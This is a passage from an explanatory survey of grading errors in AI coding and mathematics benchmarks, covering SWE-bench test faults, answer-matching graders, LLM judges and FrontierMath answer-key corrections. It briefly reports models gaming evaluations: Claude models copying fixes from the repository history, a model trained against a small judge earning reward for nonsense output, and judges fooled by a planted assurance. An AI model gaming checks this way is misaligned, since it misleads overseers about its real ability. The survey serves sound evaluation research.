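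That figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It represents about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which o3 solved reliably, so more faults may remain there. Of the 82 faulty tasks, about 49 had tests that enforced details of the original fix, 26 had tests for features that the description did not mention, and 7 had other problems.

One of the strictest tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. One issue was a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but a test file imports the function before running any tests. If a patch gives the function another name,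 Python stops with an import error and the patch fails, even if its diagrams are correct.

In one SymPy task, the tests go beyond the description. The function `nthroot_mod` is meant to find whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, it omits x = 0, which is a solution whenever p divides a. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three, but the description contains only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

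People could reasonably disagree about whether the tests or the description are at fault in the SymPy task. OpenAI classified such cases under tests in February and under incomplete descriptions in a later audit. The choice affects how hard the repaired task is, since deleting the extra tests makes it easier and adding the missing issues to the description makes it harder.

### When a model already knows the fix

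Models sometimes pass tests that would reject a newcomer's correct patch. OpenAI noticed this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter, placed its introduction around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and anticipated that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

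A model can do this without having memorised the benchmark, because Django's public release notes and later copies of the code describe the parameter. Removing SWE-bench from the training data would therefore not remove the advantage. If two models were equally good at fixing bugs, the one trained on more text about later versions of Django would still score higher. The false-reject rate then differs between models, which can reverse their ranking.

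To look for memorised solutions more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each model reproduced the gold patch or specific details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the probes show that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

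*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which models, including o3-mini, did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. Memorisation could explain this, but the outside issues may also have been harder. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, note that any comparison between an old benchmark and a new one has this weakness, because the tasks change along with the models' exposure to them. They also treat exposure and test quality as separate problems. A new task can have weak tests, and a model may have memorised the answer to a task with excellent tests.

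OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro and its written requirements

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tried to solve both problems with *SWE-Bench Pro*. To reduce exposure, they used private startup code and projects with copyleft licences, whose conditions they expected to keep those projects out of commercial training data. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. The tasks are also larger than earlier ones, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench.

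To reduce false rejects, people rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests. Where necessary, they also listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests call, which would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`. Reviewers removed irrelevant and overly broad tests. The team also ran every test three times and dropped any that gave inconsistent results.

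The written requirements also include some of the original developer's design decisions, so the model has less to work out for itself. A score on Pro therefore reflects how well a model implements a specification, which is only part of what a developer does with a vague bug report.

The additions did not prevent the faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

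| Reviewers of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share of all 731 with weak tests as the main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

The agents could run the code and inspect the rest of the project, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from gaps a developer could fill by looking around. The engineers judged more tasks to be broken and often found several faults in the same task. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

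Models can pass broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate equals 587 tasks, but only 531 are left once the 200 that the agents and the researcher judged broken are excluded. At least 56 of the passes were therefore on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks presumably had weak tests. On others, models may have guessed the hidden details, found clues to them in the code, or remembered them.

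### Two outside audits of Pro

An independent auditor had already checked 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks in February, just after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, and found that the most common fault was weak tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register with an invitation but no email address, yet the tests always supply one. The auditor also often found written requirements that no test checks, so a model can ignore them and still pass. In another task, from the Flipt project, the original developer had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The developer's tests pass only if the code repeats this mistake, so a correct patch fails. The auditor relied on Claude's analysis of individual tasks, so these findings depend partly on a language model's judgement.

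In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published a comparison that appears to show the opposite, with false rejects more common than false accepts. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSWE as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written graders that check a program's behaviour, whatever its internal structure. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An LLM judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. The published error rates for Pro were 24% for false rejects and 8.5% for false accepts, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

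These figures measure disagreement between the tests and an LLM judge, which can also be wrong. Each benchmark's 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks, because ten configurations attempted each task three times. A single task with bad tests can therefore account for 30 of the errors.

It is also unclear what the 24% and 8.5% are percentages of. Some accounts, including parts of VentureBeat's article, describe them as the share of correct patches that the tests rejected and the share of wrong patches that they accepted. But the overall error rate would then have to lie between 8.5% and 24%, and the same article says that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. The two figures add up to about a third only if both are shares of all attempts. Datacurve's website gives rounded figures of 25% false negatives and 8% false positives, without a denominator.

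The difference is large. If half of all attempts were really correct, the second reading would mean that Pro's tests rejected 48% of the correct patches and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. These figures are not a sound basis for correcting a score until the denominator is clear.

Datacurve also found another kind of undeserved pass, in which the model copied the original fix from the project's version history. Pro's test environment included the complete history, and two Claude models looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts. This accounted for roughly 18% of one model's passes and 25% of the other's. A copied patch may well be correct, so the label may be right, but it gives no evidence that the model could have written the patch. *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI describes how the group deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network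 access in its own runs.

### Starting from the patches that passed

Several teams have looked for false accepts by trying to show that patches that passed the tests were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites an early manual study of 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong.

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all the project's available tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests that would pass with either the gold patch or the AI patch, but not both. These tests revealed differences in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%).

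A patch that differs from the gold patch is not always wrong. The team inspected 77 of these 260 patches and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and, by Wu and colleagues' count, 4 to be correct. They could not tell whether the other 51 were correct, even with the code, the issue, the tests and the gold patch in front of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches raised the three tools' scores by about 6 points, assuming that the sample was typical.

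Some wrong labels come from faults in the software that reads the test logs, rather than from the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found such faults, as well as 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests. According to Wu and colleagues, correcting the log reader alone changed the verdicts on 79 Verified patches.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests further by having a language model write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never reached. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the average drop was 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder benchmark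 did not have better tests.

One example from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as wrong. A Django issue asked for the database password to go into an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches left this step out, so they fail if someone enters the password as a number. The original tests tried only a text password. A careful programmer might well handle a numeric password, but the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention one. Their new test therefore also checks a case that a newcomer would have to think of unprompted.

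Stronger tests can become too strict, so the team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the tests fitted only the gold patch, despite an automatic step meant to prevent this, and the team corrected them before calculating the results above. The team also classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches, and the most common were faulty logic and incomplete fixes. This supports the view that most rejections were deserved, though nobody outside the team has checked how many of the 2,184 patches a maintainer would also consider wrong.

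### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Before a real project accepts a patch, a maintainer reads the code as well as checking that it passes the tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed. Four active maintainers from three projects in Verified (scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

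The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, without being told which patches came from people. All 47 had passed the tests, and the projects had already merged them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary and divided all the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

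After this adjustment, the share of issues with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The study could not test the adjustment's assumption that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones.

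The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as code that failed to resolve the issue, code that broke something else, or code that worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the patches with faulty behaviour are false accepts, since the label does not cover code quality, so the 24 points are not a false-accept rate.

METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a review. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. Newer models may do better.

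The study provides much less evidence about false rejects. METR counted patches that failed the tests as unacceptable, partly because maintainers had reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16% of Verified tasks, a much higher rate, but METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

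### How the choice of tasks shapes the findings

An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. If a model keeps failing a task, a reviewer looks for something in the tests that could block a correct solution. Weak tests don't cause failures, so a task with very weak tests may never enter the sample. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that OpenAI's 138 tasks can show how tests go wrong but not how often this happens across the benchmark. Studies of passing patches miss tests that are too strict, because their samples don't include wrongly rejected patches.

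*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to check the description and tests of every task in Verified and every public task in Pro, rather than selecting tasks by failure. It flagged the tasks whose tests both models labelled as rejecting some reasonable fix, which were 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). On a separate set of clear cases, the two models had correctly flagged 89% of the tasks with strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 35% is less certain because Pro had no set of tasks known to be sound.

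In one flagged task, Django's date selector crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The tests require the corrected code to return "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values fails, even though it also stops the crash and the selector already handles other invalid dates that way.

The top 30 systems on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. This gap could mean that the tests were unfair or that the flagged tasks were harder. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements, while making sure that the gold patch still passed and the unrepaired code still failed. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

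Loosening almost any test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. For comparison, they made the model loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

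| Study | What it examined | What it could find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Mainly strict tests | About 82 of 138 tasks faulty |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Descriptions and tests of all Verified tasks | Strict tests only | 117 of 500 tasks flagged |
| Yu and colleagues | Verified patches that had passed | Weak tests only | 2,184 of 11,041 patches rejected |
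| METR | Mostly patches that had passed, from three projects | Wrong or unwelcome patches | Acceptance 24 points below the benchmark score |

The corrections partly cancel out. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the top 30 scores, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, whereas Yu and colleagues' tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. A leaderboard score could therefore be close to the truth even if many of the labels behind it were wrong. Those wrong labels would still distort a test of an error detector, because a detector that correctly identified a faulty patch would be marked wrong whenever the benchmark had accepted that patch.

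## Comparing a final answer with the target answer

For most mathematics benchmarks, the grader only has to decide whether the model's final answer is the same as the target answer, so no test suite is needed. This can be difficult because the same number can be written in many ways and the response may contain pages of working around it.

Graders usually work in three steps. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free program from a company that hosts open AI models, carries them out like this:

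1. It extracts the final answer by searching the response for a series of text patterns, from the most specific format to the loosest. If a pattern occurs several times, the last occurrence takes priority. Many prompts ask for the answer in a box, a command in LaTeX, the notation in which mathematicians type formulas.
2. It strips the formatting and converts the answer into an object in SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra.
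3. It compares this object with the target answer.

An error at any step can produce a wrong label. Extraction alone can determine the label. For example, under the rules in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a response without a boxed answer counts as wrong, whatever else it contains.

### One target, three comparisons

Suppose the target answer is √8, which is about 2.82843. A string comparison checks whether the model's answer and the target are the same text after some tidying. A numerical comparison calculates both values and accepts the model's answer if they differ by less than a set tolerance, here 0.001. A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to exactly zero. It would accept 2√2, because √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2 and the difference is therefore zero.

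| Final answer | String | Numerical | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| √8 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2√2 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2.828 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2.83 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| 99/35 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row is a false accept, because 99/35 is a different number that lies within the tolerance. The correct label for 2.828 depends on the question, which none of the three comparisons uses. If the problem asks for an exact value, 2.828 is wrong, but if it asks for three decimal places, rejecting 2.828 is a false reject.

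Math-Verify applies several comparisons in turn and lets the user set the tolerance. *Auditing the Judge* uses a stricter rule for MATH, a large set of competition problems. It compares strings after tidying the LaTeX and accepts equal decimal values only if both answers are plain numbers, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers. The paper acknowledges that this rule may mislabel equivalent forms.

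### Sets, intervals, units and rounding

The same text can also stand for different mathematical objects. (1, 2) may be a point or the interval of all numbers between 1 and 2. The order of the numbers matters for a point but not for a set, yet in an example from *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024), two existing graders rejected the answer "5, 3, 2" when the target was the set "2, 3, 5". Zhang and colleagues' grader first identifies the answer's type and then applies a comparison for that type. It agreed with human labels on 97.2% of the answers to 5,000 MATH problems, compared with 86.1% to 92.5% for three earlier graders.

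Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the target is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the target is the interval, although the two mean the same thing. This is deliberate, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for copying the inequality from the question. The rule also causes some false rejects.

Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, so an answer that leaves out the unit can still match. But a grader that ignores units will also accept 10 m when the target is 10 cm. One that keeps units without converting them will reject "180 minutes" when the target is "3 hours". Percentages raise a similar problem. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) treats x, x/100 and 100x as equal when it checks whether several attempts by a model agree. The paper scores final answers separately. If it used this rule for scoring, it would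 accept 300 when the target is 3.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a science grader that accepts numbers within one decimal place of rounding, so 6.69 matches 6.7. This is sensible for numbers of that size, but taken literally, the rule would also make 0.02 match 0.04. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, gives a better rule. MathArena's instructions for one judge allow an approximation only if the question or the target answer permits it. Applying this rule requires interpreting the question, so MathArena uses an LLM as the judge.

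### How far the grader can move a score

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three graders to the same responses from two Qwen3 models. The first grader looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the prompt had requested, and compared the answer with the target as a string. The second also looked for a boxed answer. The third was Math-Verify. The problems came from MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and from AIME, an American contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999.

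| Model and problems | "Answer:" line, strings | Boxed answers too, strings | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The first grader missed most answers because the models had learned in training to box them and often left out the "Answer:" line. Switching from the second grader to Math-Verify raised scores by 18 to 23 points on MATH-500, where many answers are fractions, roots or polynomials. It raised them by only 1 to 3 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and vary little in form. Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, but the small change on AIME suggests that most of the gain on MATH-500 came from better comparison. On MATH-500, the first grader put the 14B model 16.5 points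 ahead of the 8B model, while the other two put the 8B model ahead.

The same post re-graded the 8B model after training that made its responses shorter. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first grader but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. The training had changed the format of the answers, so that many now appeared in plain notation on an "Answer:" line. Math-Verify missed some of these, such as names and letters. A second extraction pass recovered 3.23 of the 3.35 points lost, so the model's mathematical ability had probably changed little.

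This problem affected Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems and required each response to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 models, they gained an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 points. DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, nearly tripled their scores, and the top 20 for mathematics changed almost completely. If a model fails for ignoring the requested format, the score measures whether it follows the format as well as how well it does mathematics. Readers of a mathematics ranking are unlikely to expect that, even if one could argue that such a model deserves to fail.

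### Problems with answers that are safe to match

Benchmark builders can avoid much of this trouble by choosing suitable problems and specifying the answer format. Whole-number answers, as on AIME, are the simplest choice. But a small number is easy to guess, and a lucky guess is a false accept. A model that solves 20% of the problems and guesses on the rest scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40% on average if each question has four options, but only 20.8% if a guess succeeds 1% of the time.

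FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, aims to keep the chance of guessing a correct answer below 1%. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and reviewers check each problem for shortcuts that would avoid the real work. Each answer must be an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or a SymPy expression, so that a script can check it. These measures don't help if the target answer is wrong.

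A model can also submit its answer as a program. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the model writes a Python function that returns either a symbolic expression or a description of a discrete construction, so the grader doesn't have to find the answer in prose or interpret LaTeX. But a program could calculate an integral to many digits without finding the formula that the problem asks for. The benchmark therefore bans numerical approximations, infinite series and limits in closed-form answers. A language model inspects each program for forbidden steps, so the label still partly depends on that model's judgement, even though the comparison itself is mechanical.

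### Correct answers that rules reject

Many existing datasets have answers that are harder to check. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested how well rule-based graders work on them. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each problem, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the target answers. Two people checked GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 examples, including some from a science dataset, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

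Three rule-based graders then checked the responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. About 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. But the simplest grader, which mainly matches strings, accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. The other two, Math-Verify and another grader that interprets LaTeX, accepted 92% to 93%. The three graders accepted between 78% and 88% of the correct answers on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

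In one rejected case, the target was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model had written it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the target was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle.

Math-Verify rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated.

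### Answers that LLM judges get wrong

An LLM judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a specific conversion rule. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges with Math-Verify on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people labelled every response. Math-Verify judged 67.0% of the responses correctly, GPT-4o 93.2% and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, 95.9%.

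The comparison is a little unfair to Math-Verify because half of the questions have multiple-choice or text answers, on which it scored little better than the 50% that a grader would get by rejecting everything. On numerical answers, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o. The LLM judges also made mistakes that a simple rule would prevent, such as rejecting a list of values because the order differed from the target.

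An LLM judge relies heavily on the target answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, because the model had to work out for itself whether the answer was right.

Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 harder cases on which five LLM judges had split three to two. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of them and Math-Verify on 76.0%. Neither did much better than a grader that rejected everything, which would have scored 70.9% because 709 of the responses were wrong. The team noticed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. Selecting cases on which LLM judges disagreed makes them look worse than they usually are, but the results show that they can fail on cases where strict rules do no worse.

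Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used an unrelated benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, to compare general models with xVerify, a family of models trained for grading. The comparison used 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. When the graders were given the full response and could return only a very short verdict, the xVerify models accepted 54% to 65% of the correct mathematics answers, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92%. But Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy in mathematics was lower, at 78% against 80% to 83% for the xVerify models, so it must have accepted a larger share of the wrong answers.

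A team that uses an LLM judge can check it on a sample of its own data. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports such a check for a judge that graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. One author reviewed 127 answers, found three too ambiguous to label, and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, so the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 8%.

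### Omni-MATH-2: one set of answers, two judges

The choice between two LLM judges can also change a ranking. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, comes with Omni-Judge, a language model that its builders trained to compare answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised the problems and then tested the judge.

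A mathematician read every problem twice. The revision changed 647 of them (14.6%), for example by repairing the LaTeX or restoring missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuited to comparison with an exact answer, some for more than one reason. Of these, 115 require a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 require an estimate, and 25 should be deleted because they are empty, duplicated or otherwise defective.

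A good response to one of these problems can easily get the label "incorrect". In one estimation problem, the exact answer was 130,348. GPT-5's estimate of 143,498 would have earned most of the contest's points, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong. For 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong, and a second judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong.

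The team removed the tagged problems and had both judges grade five models' answers to the remaining 4,181.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did. Its two scores differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12.0 points on the hardest quarter.

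To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 (96.4%) of the 84 cases that did not come from errors in the dataset, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the target was 1/2 + √93/6. In one of the much harder cases, the target was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The mathematicians used several language models to help confirm that the two are equal.

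Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to the roughly 8% of GPT-5's answers on which the judges disagreed. Nobody audited the rest, and both judges may have been wrong about some of them.

GPT-5's scores under Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini differ by only one point, even though the two judges disagreed on 338 answers. This implies that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If the audited sample was typical, Omni-Judge wrongly rejected many answers and wrongly accepted many others, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the score.

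### Rules first, then a judge

Strict rules reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and LLM judges accept some wrong ones, so many teams combine the two. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) first checks answers automatically with SymPy, then uses an LLM judge to review only those that SymPy rejected. The judge can restore correct answers, but it never sees the wrong answers that SymPy accepted, and it may accept more wrong answers itself.

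Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement with several small judges. The table gives their results for Skywork-OR1, with the published rates converted into counts per 1,000 correct answers. The last column shows how often each judge, working alone, accepted a wrong answer that began with an assurance such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct".

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Fooled by an assurance |
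|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 877 | 11 | Not tested |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 903 | 44 | 21.7% |
| With general-verifier | 976 | 20 | 22.1% |
| With xVerify-3B | 958 | 11 | 0.2% |

Adding the general-purpose DeepSeek model as a judge increased the number of correct answers accepted by 26, but it also increased the number of wrong answers accepted by 33. The two judges trained for grading were much more accurate on ordinary answers, though one of them, general-verifier, was just as easy to fool.

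These tricks can arise without anyone planning them. Huang and colleagues rewarded a model during training using another small judge that they had trained. After about 450 rounds, the model began to collect rewards for responses that were just a single "{" or long nonsense. A benchmark with a similar judge could give such a model a high score for the same reason.

Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but not always. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted a lone symbol or similar empty answer 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. Huang and colleagues recommend judges like xVerify, which give a verdict without writing reasoning first and so leave less text for a trick to influence. But the xVerify models rejected more than a third of the correct mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

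## Errors in the answer keys

If the target answer is wrong, even a grader that compares answers perfectly will reject a correct answer (a false reject) and accept one that matches the key's error (a false accept). Better comparison rules can't fix this, and an LLM judge probably won't either, because it relies heavily on the target.

### Where target answers come from

Textbook and exam questions usually come with checked answers, but benchmark builders can lose material when they copy the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from 15 older benchmarks. One exam question in their samples is missing the equations that define its curve. Contest problems can have similar gaps, as the revision of Omni-MATH showed.

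A program can generate a question and its answer together, which avoids arithmetic slips. Vendrow and colleagues found no faults in two sets of 200 generated logic questions, but nine in a third generated set of object-counting questions. A program that starts from existing problems, like the one used to create GSM-Hard, can also carry over their faults.

Other benchmark builders pay people to write new problems. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), the school-level problems in GSM8K came from freelancers and later from a data-labelling company. Experts in the field write the problems for research-level benchmarks. They are less likely to make elementary mistakes, but because each problem is new, the target answer at first depends on the writer's calculation alone.

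The simplest error in an answer key is a wrong answer. One question in SVAMP, another set of school problems, describes 14 bags that hold 28 cookies in total and asks how many bags there are. The stored answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

In other cases the question omits an assumption that the answer depends on. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One question asked for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins to three decimal places. It didn't specify whether the interaction terms were products of two Pauli matrices or of two spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, but the resulting energies differ by a factor of four, and only one can match the key.

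A question can also contradict itself. One GSM8K problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls", so the answer depends on which number the reader uses. Other questions have several valid answers but a key that lists only some of them, which is especially common in reading comprehension tests. In samples from three such benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabelled between 19% and 36% of the questions, largely because the questions were too open to list every acceptable answer.

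Finally, the checking script may be faulty even when the question and the target answer are sound. In a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the target was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's script compares their structure, so it gave the model's answer no credit.

### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

Such faults can persist even when experts write and review the problems, as happened with FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Before the launch in November 2024, Epoch AI arranged a second review of a random subsample. About 1 problem in 20 needed correction, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues described as comparable to that of other major machine-learning benchmarks. They promised more expert review and more rewards for people who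 reported errors.

The estimates rose gradually over the following year. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gave the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the key or the checking script. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at that point, but used 10% as a cautious figure.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350 problems, and the other counts come from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 is a later set of exceptionally hard problems.

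| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Left in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the faults as "small but critical errors". Most were evidently easy to repair once found, at least outside Tier 4, where 7 of the 19 faulty problems had to be removed.

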